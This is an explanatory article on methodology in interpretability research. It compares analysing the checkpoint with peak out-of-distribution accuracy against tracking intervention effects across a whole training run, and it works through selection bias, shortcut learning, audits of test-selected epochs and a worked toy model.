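# Choosing training checkpoints for interpretability: the peak out-of-distribution epoch or the whole trajectory

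## Checkpoints, shifted tests and interventions

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Most of its methods examine one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but training produces a long series of these sets. Researchers therefore have to choose which to study, and their choice can change what they find. One practice is to study the weights from the point in training when the network scored best on data unlike its training data. Another is to repeat the same analysis at intervals throughout training and track how the results change.

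Suppose a researcher trains a sentiment classifier, a network that labels product reviews as positive or negative. By an accident of collection, 95% of the negative reviews in the training data are in capital letters, compared with 5% of the positive ones. Training runs for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and the researcher saves a copy of the weights after each epoch. Each copy is a checkpoint, a working classifier that the researcher can load and examine later.

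In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of reviews that a checkpoint labels correctly in new data like the training data, capitals included. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same share in data that differ from the training data in a specified way. The shift must be specified because a checkpoint can do well under one shift and badly under another. Here, capitals predict the label in training but not under the shift, so they are a shortcut if the classifier uses them. The wording of the review is the core feature because it predicts the label in both settings.

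The case is invented but plausible. Google Research's *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* gives the example of film-review classifiers for which the phrase "7 out of 10" is enough to produce a positive prediction, even after someone rewrites the rest of the review to be negative. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), a study of image classifiers, uses "spurious feature" for what others call a "shortcut", and divides shortcut learning into encoding the spurious feature and forgetting the core feature.

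### Removing the shortcut and flipping it

A researcher can break the link between capitals and sentiment in two ways. In a shortcut-removed test, every review is in the same letter case, so case gives no information about sentiment. In a shortcut-flipped test, the proportions are reversed, so 95% of the positive reviews are in capitals. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, two extreme classifiers would score as follows.

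| Classifier | ID accuracy | Shortcut removed | Shortcut flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the capitals | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Uses only the wording, and gets 85% of reviews right | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Most real classifiers fall between these extremes, where the two tests can score the same weights very differently. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, fine-tuned six language models to tell attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, with the subject's gender as a shortcut of 95% strength. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random pair of examples, one from each class, in the right order (0.5 is guessing). The models averaged 0.271 when the shortcut was reversed. They averaged 0.919 when a language model removed the references to gender from the same biographies, close to the 0.938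 of models fine-tuned on balanced data. From the reversed score alone, a reader might have concluded that the models had learned almost nothing about the two occupations.

The mathematics behind this is short. Assume that wording and letter case are independent once the label is fixed, and that the classifier has matched the training data exactly. Matton and colleagues show that its log-odds then split into two terms:

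log-odds(positive, given the review) = log-odds(positive, given the wording) + λ(case)

where λ(case) = ln [P(case | positive) / P(case | negative)].

For capitals, λ is ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.94, so capitals divide the odds of "positive" by 19. If a review's wording favours "positive" by ten to one, putting it in capitals lowers the odds to about one to two, and the classifier labels it negative. The flipped test contains many such reviews, so a classifier that uses the wording correctly can still do badly on it.

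The formula also shows how the shortcut-removed test can mislead. Suppose the researcher removes the shortcut by putting every review in lower case. In training, lower case went with positive reviews, so it multiplies the classifier's odds of "positive" by 19. A review whose wording is ten to one against "positive" now comes out at nearly two to one in favour. Because the odds for every review are multiplied by the same factor, the ranking and AUROC do not change, but accuracy at the usual cut-off of one half can fall a good deal. Matton and colleagues concede that it may be impossible in practice to find a neutral value to use instead. It therefore seems sensible to report a ranking measure alongside shortcut-removed accuracy.

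Flipped tests also differ in how completely they reverse a shortcut. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted shortcuts in three text-classification datasets by three mechanisms. In one, an inserted word agreed with the label 70% of the time in half of the training data, 90% in the other half, and never in the OOD test. They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimization, which penalises features whose link to the label varies between parts of the training data. In all nine combinations, ordinary training had higher ID accuracy, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, and lower OOD accuracy, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The comparison was between two training methods, not two checkpoints of one run, but a researcher choosing by ID accuracy would have picked the more shortcut-dependent model every time. Gaps between ordinary and shifted tests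 are fairly common. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), which pairs normal test sets with "anti-test" sets, reports that the language model BERT lost more than ten points on the anti-test sets for every type of shortcut it covers.

### Interventions

Test scores describe a checkpoint's behaviour but not what happens inside it. A feature is encoded if a researcher can read it from the activations, the values the network computes between input and output, and it is used if changing it there changes the output. Researchers usually read features with a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, warns that a successful probe establishes only a correlation, because the information may be present without affecting the output.

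To test whether a model uses an internal component or direction, the researcher alters that one component or direction, holds everything else fixed, and records the change in a chosen output measure. This change is the intervention effect. For the sentiment classifier, the measure might be the log-odds of "negative".

Ablation removes the contribution of a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text) or a whole layer by setting its output to zero or to an average. The researcher then records how the model's output changes. If the capitals affect the classifier less after a certain head is removed, that head was part of the shortcut. A null result is harder to interpret. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) points out that several neurons may perform the same function, so removing any one of them has little effect even though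 the function matters.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. The researcher feeds in a positive review in lower case, stores the activation at one component, then feeds in the same review in capitals and overwrites that component's activation with the stored one. If the capitals had changed the predicted label to negative and the patch changes it back to positive, the component carries information about letter case that the output depends on. Patching from the capitalised run into the lower-case run tests whether the label stays positive.

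Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations. One way to get the vector is to subtract the average activation on lower-case reviews from the average on the same reviews in capitals. If adding it to lower-case reviews pushes the output towards "negative", the vector is enough to trigger the shortcut without any capitals in the text. The experimenter chooses how much to scale the vector, and a large scale can drive the activations to values that no real review would produce.

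Each of these methods needs a control, such as a random component or a random direction of the same length. A sweep is the same intervention repeated over a range of layers, components or checkpoints. In a classifier with 12 layers, a sweep over the layers of one checkpoint takes 12 measurements, and a sweep over the layers of all 20 checkpoints takes 240. When the sweep runs over checkpoints, with the effect measured in the same way at each, the resulting curve is the effect trajectory:

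E(t) = output measure at checkpoint t with the intervention − output measure at checkpoint t without it

The onset of an effect is the first checkpoint at which it exceeds its control by a preset margin and stays there.

### Rules for choosing a checkpoint

Researchers have four usual ways to settle which weights to analyse.

- They take the final checkpoint, which is often the only one available.
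- They take the checkpoint with the best ID validation accuracy, on data held back from training. Leavitt and Morcos did this for nearly all their results.
- They take the peak-OOD checkpoint, the one with the highest measured OOD accuracy in the run. The winning score will tend to flatter the checkpoint, since it is the largest of several noisy measurements.
- They take a periodic grid, with checkpoints at fixed or steadily widening intervals. The course material of Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, recommends 8 to 15 checkpoints with logarithmic spacing, for example at steps 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and so on up to 100,000, and has students plot the ablation effect against the training step.

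The peak-OOD procedure, applied to the sentiment classifier, goes like this:

1. Save a checkpoint after every epoch.
2. Measure the accuracy of all 20 on a stated OOD test.
3. Keep the checkpoint with the highest score.
4. Sweep the interventions over the layers and components of that checkpoint alone.

Its question is how the network computes its answers at the point in the run where it generalises best to the shifted data.

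The trajectory procedure moves the decisions forward:

1. Fix the saving schedule before training starts.
2. Fix the intervention, the test reviews, the output measure and the control.
3. Apply the same intervention to every checkpoint.
4. Plot the effect and its control against training time, and look for an onset, a rise or a decline.

It is meant to answer when the network comes to depend on the capitals, and whether that dependence lasts.

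Both procedures can use the same 20 checkpoint files, with the peak-OOD checkpoint as one point on the trajectory, but they suit different questions. A mechanism found at the peak in epoch 4 may be gone by epoch 20, and a curve for one layer does not cover the others. No published study appears to apply both procedures to the same training runs and compare the conclusions, so the case for either has to draw on separate work about model selection, training dynamics and causal interventions.

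### Where the demand for trajectories came from

The title of Naomi Saphra's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, is a mocking name for the habit of studying only finished models. She compares this habit to biology before Darwin, when people explained an animal's traits without asking how they had come about. A structure inside a network may be like the human tailbone, useful at an earlier stage but no longer used. Someone who sees only the last checkpoint could easily invent a purpose for it.

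One study trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. The researchers nearly took these clusters as evidence of distinct solutions, but one cluster might simply have held slower runs that would later join the other. Earlier checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, though some other models crossed to the cluster that generalised better.

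In the essay, Saphra recommends applying any analysis to several intermediate checkpoints and writes that this adds very little overhead. That is fair for a probe or an accuracy score but optimistic for a full sweep of interventions, as the increase from 12 measurements to 240 suggests. Saphra acknowledges that causal claims still need interventions, and that some simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, need no training history. Saphra also cautions that an intervention is itself a kind of distribution shift, so a network may react to it erratically whatever its normal strategy.

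Saphra also co-wrote a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, so the two texts are not independent. In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to treat models as snapshots of a process. They observe that most work on circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular behaviour, studies a single model and often a single checkpoint. They also want researchers to check interpretations with shifted tests, because an account of a real mechanism should predict what the network does once the competing shortcuts are broken. Their best example of a misleading endpoint is the class-selective neuron.

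A class-selective neuron responds strongly to one class of image and weakly to the rest, which makes it an appealing explanation of how a network classifies images. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that discourages selectivity. Accuracy rose by more than 2% in one network, and in another they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy. Biderman and colleagues summarise this as selective neurons harming performance, which fits the first network better than the second, where the neurons were unnecessary but not harmful. Both results made it puzzling that networks develop selective neurons at all.

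In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, for 90 epochs and measured class selectivity at every epoch. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell within the next few in the early and intermediate layers. They also ablated neurons at different points in training, starting with the most selective, and compared the results with ablation in random order. Ablating the selective neurons reduced accuracy more in the early epochs than later, while the effect of random ablation stayed roughly constant. The pattern was weaker in one of the three blocks of early and intermediate layers, and in the last block the selective neurons mattered throughout training.

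"Vestigial" is a reasonable word for this, although the selective neurons were never the most important ones in the early and intermediate layers. Random removal did more harm there than selective removal at every epoch, so the selective neurons were only more important early on than they later became. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that these neurons offer a crude early solution to the task, which they call a shortcut. It is not a shortcut in the same sense as the capital letters, and their accuracy figures come from ordinary ImageNet data with no shifted test.

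They then intervened on training by adding a strong penalty on selectivity. Applied from the start, the penalty impaired accuracy for as long as it stayed on, whereas applying it from epoch 5 onward did almost no harm. Starting it at epoch 1 was nearly as harmless, which puts the sensitive period within the first pass through the data. When they lifted the early penalty after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover.

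## Choosing the checkpoint with the highest out-of-distribution score

A researcher who follows the peak-OOD procedure sets this kind of history aside and chooses

t* = the t that maximises Â(t)

where Â(t) is the measured accuracy of checkpoint t on the OOD test. It is an estimate from a finite number of test items, equal to the checkpoint's true accuracy on the shifted data, A(t), plus a sampling error. The researcher wants the checkpoint with the highest A(t) and gets the one with the highest sum of the two.

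### The case for the peak

The procedure is cheap, since it needs only one sweep of interventions and an accuracy score for each checkpoint.

Choosing this checkpoint also lets the researcher study the wanted behaviour where it is strongest. For example, a researcher might ablate components to find the ones that respond to a review's wording. If the checkpoint gets 80% of the shortcut-flipped reviews right, ablating those components can cause a large drop in accuracy, which is easier to tell from the control than the small drop possible at a checkpoint that gets only 10% right.

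Choosing the checkpoint with the highest out-of-distribution score is particularly suitable for finding out whether the run ever produced a network that solves the task using the core feature. One such network is enough to show that it did, whatever happened to the network later in training.

Selecting by ID accuracy can miss such a network. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a set of ten time-series benchmarks, includes artificial signals with a low-frequency and a high-frequency component. The high frequency agreed with the label 75% of the time in both training and test. The low frequency agreed 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test, which makes it a shortcut. When training settings were chosen by ID validation accuracy, all nine training methods scored about 10% on the test, where guessing gives 50%. Choosing by test accuracy instead raised invariant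 risk minimization to 58.8% and a related method, VREx, to 63.7%. Sampling luck cannot produce differences of about 50 points. The search had included the better models, but they had lower ID accuracy than the models that used the shortcut.

That choice was between training settings, but the same reasoning applies to epochs. In the same experiment, ordinary training reached only 12.1% even when settings were chosen by test accuracy, so the highest-scoring model in a set can still depend on the shortcut. A peak score needs to be compared with chance and with the accuracy the core feature alone would allow, which is 75% here.

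### How much of a peak can be luck

Suppose the sentiment classifier's true accuracy on the flipped test is 80% at all 20 checkpoints, and the test has 500 reviews. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 20 will be on average 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 83.3%. The epoch of this "peak" is arbitrary, since every checkpoint was equally likely to score highest.

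The draws are not really independent, because every checkpoint faces the same 500 reviews. If the sample happens to contain many easy ones, all the scores go up together. With the same correlation ρ between every pair of errors, the expected inflation is

m(k) × √(1 − ρ) × √(A(1 − A) / n)

where k is the number of checkpoints, n the number of test items, and m(k) the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. A correlation of 0.75 halves the inflation, to 1.7 points. It does nothing to make the winning epoch less arbitrary.

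| Checkpoints compared | 500 items, independent errors | 500 items, correlation 0.75 | 2,000 items, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 points | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 3.3 points | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Saving checkpoints more often thus makes the peak look higher even if the network never improves.

When one checkpoint is truly better than the rest, the highest score is more likely to identify it, but still not reliably. Suppose one checkpoint has a true accuracy of 82% and the other 19 have 80%. With 500 reviews, the better one gets the highest score only about a quarter of the time if the checkpoints' errors are independent, and a little under two thirds of the time if their correlation is 0.75. The neighbours of the best checkpoint are often nearly as good, so missing it by one epoch may do no harm, but missing it by ten could mean studying a different mechanism.

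Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this inflation in real runs. They fine-tuned language models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on example answers, mostly to mathematics problems. Across 75 runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each, the median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points. To test how much of that gap a researcher could gain by choosing a checkpoint, they randomly split the test items in half 200 times. For each split, they picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves.

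The chosen checkpoint scored 1.33 points higher than the final one on the half used to choose it, but only 0.05 points higher on the other half, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to +0.34. Almost all of the 1.33-point advantage was luck, and it is close to the 1.7 points in the correlated example.

In 60 of the mathematics runs, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to just over 300 raised the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on separate test items by 0.32 points. With the larger set, selecting by accuracy beat selecting by validation loss by 0.71 points, but its gain over keeping the final checkpoint was 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35. In twelve new runs on commonsense questions, with 1,024 validation questions and a protocol fixed before training, the gain over the final checkpoint was 0.09 points, and the interval again included zero. Chang and colleagues treat such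 intervals as inconclusive, not as proof that the choice makes no difference. The gain also varied around its average, and was positive in 9 of the 19 mathematical configurations and negative in 10.

This study did not examine shifted tests. Its runs were also short, at most 756 steps from an already capable model, and true accuracy may have changed little after the first checkpoints. In a run where a shortcut forms, OOD accuracy can rise and fall by far more than a point or two, so selecting by score can pick up real differences between checkpoints. The inflation in the selected checkpoint's score still carries over, because it depends on the number of checkpoints and test items and on how far the checkpoints' errors overlap, whatever the test contains.

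How researchers use the score during training also matters. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using a validation score. In the first, they completed the planned training and then used the score to choose a checkpoint. In the second, they also used the score to stop training early, once it had not improved for a set number of epochs. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and ResNet-50 on two image datasets, varying the training loss, the validation criterion and the final measure separately.

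No criterion was best in every case. When training ran to completion, choosing a checkpoint by the measure of interest often did as well as choosing by validation loss, or better, but with early stopping it could do worse. Chang and colleagues cite the study as favouring loss-based validation, which fits only some of the early-stopping results. For interpretability, it is better to let the run finish, because stopping early leaves no later checkpoints to study.

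Apicella and colleagues judge each selector by how far its chosen checkpoint scores below the best test score in the run. That best score is itself a maximum of noisy scores, so in the flat run at 80%, every selector would appear to fall short even though no checkpoint was better than another.

### Oracle selection

Domain generalization trains models on data from several sources, such as different hospitals or recording devices, and tests them on a source absent from training. Researchers in this branch of machine learning have argued for years about how to select a model. Selecting with labels from the test source is called oracle selection, because a developer would not have those labels before deployment. DomainBed, an influential image benchmark, made the selection rule an explicit part of comparing methods. According to *HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026), a benchmark for recognising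 human activity from sensors, DomainBed came with three selection rules, and ordinary training often matched or beat more elaborate methods under careful testing.

Gagnon-Audet and colleagues follow DomainBed's workflow and use three rules when the test source is new:

- Train-domain validation picks the model with the best average accuracy on held-back data from the training sources.
- Test-domain validation picks the model with the best accuracy on the test source, but looks only at the final checkpoint of each run.
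- Oracle train-domain validation also picks by test accuracy, but looks only at the checkpoint of each run that did best on the training sources.

Both rules that use test labels allow only one test evaluation per run. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues note that the restriction to final checkpoints effectively rules out early stopping. The restriction also limits how much chance error inflates the highest score. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues try 20 settings for each method, so the rule takes the highest of 20 scores. With 20 checkpoints per run and no restriction, it would take the highest of 400. By the arithmetic above, the expected maximum of independent errors would then rise from 1.87 to 2.97 standard errors.

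Counting only the final checkpoint also lowers the scores of methods whose OOD accuracy peaks early. If a method climbs to 80% in epoch 4 and falls to 30% by the end of training, it scores 30% instead of the 80% it would get if researchers could pick any epoch. Without test labels, nobody would have known to stop at epoch 4.

On five real-world datasets, oracle train-domain validation raised the average score of ordinary training from 66.4% to 68.3%. Using test labels therefore added about two points there, compared with around 50 points for the best methods on the artificial signals. The size of the gain probably depends on whether some candidates avoid a strong shortcut that the others use.

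The peak-OOD procedure breaks these rules. This is defensible when the aim is to find a mechanism rather than to rank training methods, but the score is still an oracle score and isn't comparable to benchmark results from final checkpoints.

### Test-selected epochs in intrusion detection

In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) audited programs that look for attacks in a computer's records of processes, files and network connections. These detectors mostly learn from harmless activity alone, so attacks are by design unlike the training data. Moon et al. found that the released code for two of the detectors, Orthrus and Velox, uses test scores to choose the training checkpoint.

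To measure the effect, they trained 40 copies of each detector on each of two datasets, CADETS and THEIA, and scored seven checkpoints of every copy. The score, attack detection precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector ranks parts of every attack above harmless activity. They then applied several checkpoint selection rules to the same copies.

| Dataset and detector | Epoch with the copy's own best test score | Epoch with the best average test score in the other 39 copies | Final checkpoint |
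|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS, Orthrus | 0.526 | 0.257 | 0.280 |
| CADETS, Velox | 0.334 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| THEIA, Orthrus | 0.565 | 0.311 | 0.274 |
| THEIA, Velox | 0.755 | 0.423 | 0.423 |

The detectors ranked in the same order under every rule, with Orthrus first on CADETS and Velox first on THEIA. However, the scores fell by 0.16 to 0.33, and Orthrus's lead on CADETS shrank from 0.19 with test-selected epochs to 0.10 with final checkpoints. These effects were large compared with the rest of the audit. Across the 30 configurations, the final checkpoint scored lower in 26, and the median fall was 0.032.

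The middle column helps explain the fall. When each copy's epoch was chosen using the other 39 copies, the score was close to the final checkpoint's. If the detectors had generally been better at some earlier epoch, this method would have selected it, and the score would have stayed high. Most of the gain therefore came from picking a different epoch for each copy.

The gain may not have been all luck, since each copy might really have been at its best at a different epoch. The same test labels can't be used to tell a real peak from a lucky score. A second set of attacks could be used for this, but labelled attacks are scarce. On CADETS, the labels used for Orthrus mark 46 of 357,173 scored items, which may be why the scores moved so much between epochs.

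A rule that doesn't use test labels can distort a comparison too. In a further experiment, Moon and colleagues compared ten copies each of a graph encoder and a linear encoder. When they chose the epoch with the smallest loss on harmless validation data, the graph encoder had a large lead. With final checkpoints, the linear encoder's average was slightly higher, but not by enough to establish which was better. The validation rule had selected the first saved checkpoint for six of the ten linear copies. They present this only as an illustration, since the linear encoder's released code contained a defect.

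### When one test set does two jobs

In interpretability work, researchers often use the same OOD items to choose the epoch and then to measure the interventions. The two results are therefore not independent, and the resulting error has a predictable direction.

Suppose a researcher ablates an attention head in the checkpoint that has a true accuracy of 80% but scored 83.3% on the 500 reviews used to select it. The ablation changes the labels of some reviews but leaves true accuracy the same, because it corrects as many mistakes as it introduces. The ablated network was not selected for its score on these reviews, so it keeps only part of the original's 3.3 points of luck. If the two networks' sampling errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ablated network's expected score is 80 + 0.5 × 3.3, or about 81.7%. The researcher sees accuracy fall by about 1.7 points and wrongly concludes that the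 head contributes to accuracy.

Suppose the head carries the shortcut, and removing it truly raises accuracy on the flipped test from 80% to 85%. The expected measured accuracy rises from 83.3% to 86.7%, a gain of 3.3 points instead of 5. This is the more worrying error in a study of shortcuts, because the peak checkpoint will seem to depend on the capitals less than it does.

A random control helps only if it changes the predictions about as much as the real intervention does. If ablating a random component changes very few predicted labels, the checkpoint keeps nearly all of its lucky correct predictions and the control score barely falls. The drop caused by losing lucky predictions under the real intervention can then still be mistaken for an effect of the ablated component.

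### Keeping the choice apart from the measurement

The simplest remedy is to split the OOD set, choose the checkpoint on one part and measure accuracy and interventions on the other. Related items, such as the same review in capitals and in lower case, have to stay in the same part. Splitting makes the accuracy estimate less precise. With 250 reviews in each half, the standard error at 80% accuracy rises from 1.8 to 2.5 points.

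Cross-validation uses the data more fully. The researcher divides the set into five parts, chooses the epoch on four, measures the effect on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used once for measurement. If the chosen epoch differs between rounds, the averaged effect describes the selection procedure and not any one network. If the peak moves from epoch 6 to epoch 15 when a different fifth of the reviews is held out, the researcher cannot identify a peak from these data.

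A split protects the result only if the researcher records the chosen epoch before running any intervention and keeps to it. Otherwise, the researcher may be tempted to try several checkpoints near the peak and report the one with the clearest mechanism. Moon and colleagues ask researchers to declare before the test how they will choose the checkpoint and which data they may use to choose it. They accept labelled validation data if it is separate from the test data.

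Chang and colleagues' results are also a good reason to report the final checkpoint alongside the peak. In the sentiment example, this raises the number of interventions from 12 to 24. If both checkpoints give the same answer, the choice between them mattered little for that finding, but if they differ, the researcher has a reason to test the checkpoints in between.

It also helps to report how many other checkpoints are statistically indistinguishable from the top one. With 500 reviews and a correlation of 0.75 between two checkpoints' results, the standard error of their difference is about 1.3 points, so a checkpoint two points below the peak could easily be just as good.

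### Choosing without OOD labels

Another way to protect the OOD set is not to use it for the choice at all. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, propose GeoScore, which ranks the checkpoints of a run from their activations on ID data. For each class, it links examples that are among each other's nearest neighbours in activation space. From the resulting graph it computes two quantities:

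- The torsion proxy is the sum of the logarithms of the non-zero eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes its connections. It reflects how many alternative routes connect the examples of a class.
- The mean curvature compares the neighbourhoods of linked examples. For a link between u and v it is 1 − W(u, v)/d(u, v), where d is the distance between them in the graph and W is the cost of moving the neighbourhood of one onto that of the other. Overlapping neighbourhoods give a high value.

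GeoScore standardises both over the run and subtracts the curvature from the torsion proxy. The lowest result wins.

Hazratian and Zia tested it on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images. Across the checkpoints, torsion had a rank correlation of −0.88 with OOD accuracy, slightly weaker than the −0.91 for the plain size of the activations. In the selection test, GeoScore picked epoch 160, with an OOD accuracy of 86.25%. The best checkpoint was epoch 199, at 89.75%, which appears to be the last one saved. If so, keeping the final checkpoint would have beaten GeoScore by 3.5 points without computing any score.

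On a second shifted test, Tiny-ImageNet-C, epoch 40 scored highest of the same checkpoints, at 33.0%. GeoScore chose epoch 60, which scored about half a point lower. Changing the test moved the peak by about 160 epochs, although the top scores were so close that epoch 40 may have scored highest by chance.

*TopoGeoScore* (Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen, 2026) adds a measure of loops and fragments in the graphs and learns how to weight the parts. The weights should keep the score almost unchanged when the activations are rotated or slight noise is added, and make it worse when the labels are shuffled. The new score had a rank correlation of −0.945 with accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a fresh set of similar images. It picked the best of the 21 checkpoints, as did torsion alone. That checkpoint had the same 89.75% accuracy as epoch 199 in the earlier paper, so keeping the last checkpoint would probably have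 done equally well.

One ablation result looks like an artefact. Removing the term that rewards stability seems to cut the selected accuracy on corrupted images from 92.5% to 70.5%, but these figures exactly match the accuracies of the usual choice at the mildest and harshest levels of corruption. The analysis pooled all five levels, so the drop may come from testing the same checkpoint on more heavily corrupted images.

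More generally, if OOD accuracy rises throughout a run, anything else that changes steadily with training will correlate with it, including the epoch number, so the high correlations need to be interpreted with care. Hazratian and colleagues point this out for their experiments on a citation network, where one of their measures had a correlation of 0.94 with test accuracy, but 0.37 once they controlled for the epoch and ID validation accuracy. A useful test of these selectors would be to compare their choices with the final checkpoint in a run where OOD accuracy peaks early and then falls.

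The paper comes closest to testing a shortcut with HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which word overlap misleads language models about whether one sentence implies the other. This test compares five separately trained models, not checkpoints of one run, and the geometric measures tracked accuracy on HANS less well than accuracy on ordinary data. The paper acknowledges that in-distribution activations cannot reveal a shift that does not affect them.

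This approach may work less well when a network relies on a shortcut. In the sentiment data, a network that groups reviews by letter case will also place most negative reviews close together, so its class graphs could look as tidy as those of a network that uses the wording.

Chang and colleagues' other label-free rule has a similar weakness. It keeps the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer across the run's checkpoints. On their ordinary test items, it did about as well as selecting by accuracy. If most checkpoints follow the capitals on flipped reviews, though, the most common answer is the shortcut's, and the rule would favour the checkpoint that follows the capitals most consistently.

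## What a peak in out-of-distribution accuracy says about the mechanism

A peak in OOD accuracy can be real, and not a result of the sampling variation that Chang and colleagues measured. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that the OOD performance of language models peaked early in fine-tuning on example answers, for instance a fifth of the way through, and then fell while ID accuracy kept rising. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes a similar decline while the loss on both the training data and the ID test kept falling.

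A researcher who analyses only the peak-OOD checkpoint usually relies on at least one of three premises:

- The peak model holds the most general mechanism of the run.
- It uses the shortcut least.
- What the interventions find in it also holds for the final model.

All three can be false even when every accuracy score is exactly right.

### An invented run with two weights

A made-up version of the sentiment classifier shows how. Only two quantities in it change during training. The core weight, a(t), is how strongly the wording of a review pushes the output towards the right label at epoch t. The shortcut weight, b(t), is how strongly the capitals push it.

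a(t) = 3(1 − e^(−t/5))

b(t) = 0.2(t − 2) from epoch 2, and 0 before that

The core weight rises quickly and levels off near 3. The shortcut weight stays at zero until epoch 2, then grows by 0.2 per epoch.

To keep the arithmetic simple, letter case points to the wrong label in every review of this flipped test. The two weights therefore pull in opposite directions, and the total push towards the right label is a − b plus noise. The noise differs between reviews and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The classifier gets a review right when the total is positive, so its accuracy is

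Φ(a − b)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a given value. Ablating the shortcut sets b to zero and raises accuracy to Φ(a).

| Epoch | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Flipped-test accuracy | With the shortcut ablated | Gain from ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0 | 83.9% | 83.9% | 0 points |
| 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.70 | 90.3% | 97.7% | 7.4 |
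| 10 | 2.59 | 1.60 | 84.0% | 99.5% | 15.5 |
| 15 | 2.85 | 2.60 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 39.9 |
| 20 | 2.95 | 3.60 | 25.6% | 99.8% | 74.2 |

Accuracy peaks where a − b is largest, which is where the two weights grow at the same rate. The core weight grows at 0.6e^(−t/5) per epoch and the shortcut weight at 0.2, so the rates are equal at t = 5 ln 3, or about epoch 5.5. By then the classifier has been using the capitals for three and a half epochs.

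### The most general mechanism

The core weight grows from 2.00 at the peak to 2.95 by epoch 20. With the capitals ablated, the last checkpoint gets 99.8% of the reviews right and the peak checkpoint 97.7%. The last checkpoint therefore has the better mechanism for using the wording, although it has the worst flipped score in the table. The flipped test measures the balance between the two weights, so a researcher who wants the strongest core mechanism would do better to take a late checkpoint and ablate the shortcut.

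OOD accuracy can also rise for reasons that have little to do with generality. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* attributes the gain in OOD reasoning between checkpoints 50 and 140 mainly to better arithmetic. Comparing those checkpoints would therefore mostly show how the model does arithmetic, rather than how it transfers its reasoning to new problems.

In some runs, though, the peak checkpoint does hold the most general solution. The best-studied cases involve in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. In 2023, *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* showed that this ability can fade. In its experiments, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, first learned to use the examples in the input and later relied on information stored in their weights, while the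 training loss kept falling.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a similar change in a setting where both of the competing solutions have exact formulas. Each input is a sequence of 16 pairs. The first member of a pair is a list of eight random numbers, and the second is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight weights, which together make up a "task", stay the same throughout a sequence, and the transformer has to predict each sum from the pairs before it. In training, every task comes from a fixed set of M tasks. There are two ways to make the prediction:

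- Ridge regression estimates the eight weights from the pairs so far, with a pull towards zero. It needs no knowledge of the training tasks and works on new ones.
- The dMMSE predictor (discrete minimum mean squared error) compares the pairs with each of the M training tasks and averages those tasks, giving more weight to the ones that fit. No predictor has a lower expected error on the training distribution, but it does worse on new tasks.

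Carroll and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps at each of 24 values of M, saving 2,203 checkpoints per run. Their OOD test measures loss on new tasks, so the equivalent of peak accuracy is the checkpoint with the lowest OOD loss.

| Training tasks (M) | Step with the lowest OOD loss | Course of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 4 | 0, 20 and 40 | Goes straight to dMMSE |
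| 16 | 2,570 | Approaches ridge, then changes to dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | Approaches ridge, then changes to dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | Approaches ridge, then changes to dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | Approaches ridge, ends between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | Goes to ridge and stays there |

With 16 to 128 tasks, the checkpoint with the lowest OOD loss is a good one to study because the network is close to the general solution there. A researcher who had only the final weights would find the memorised solution instead.

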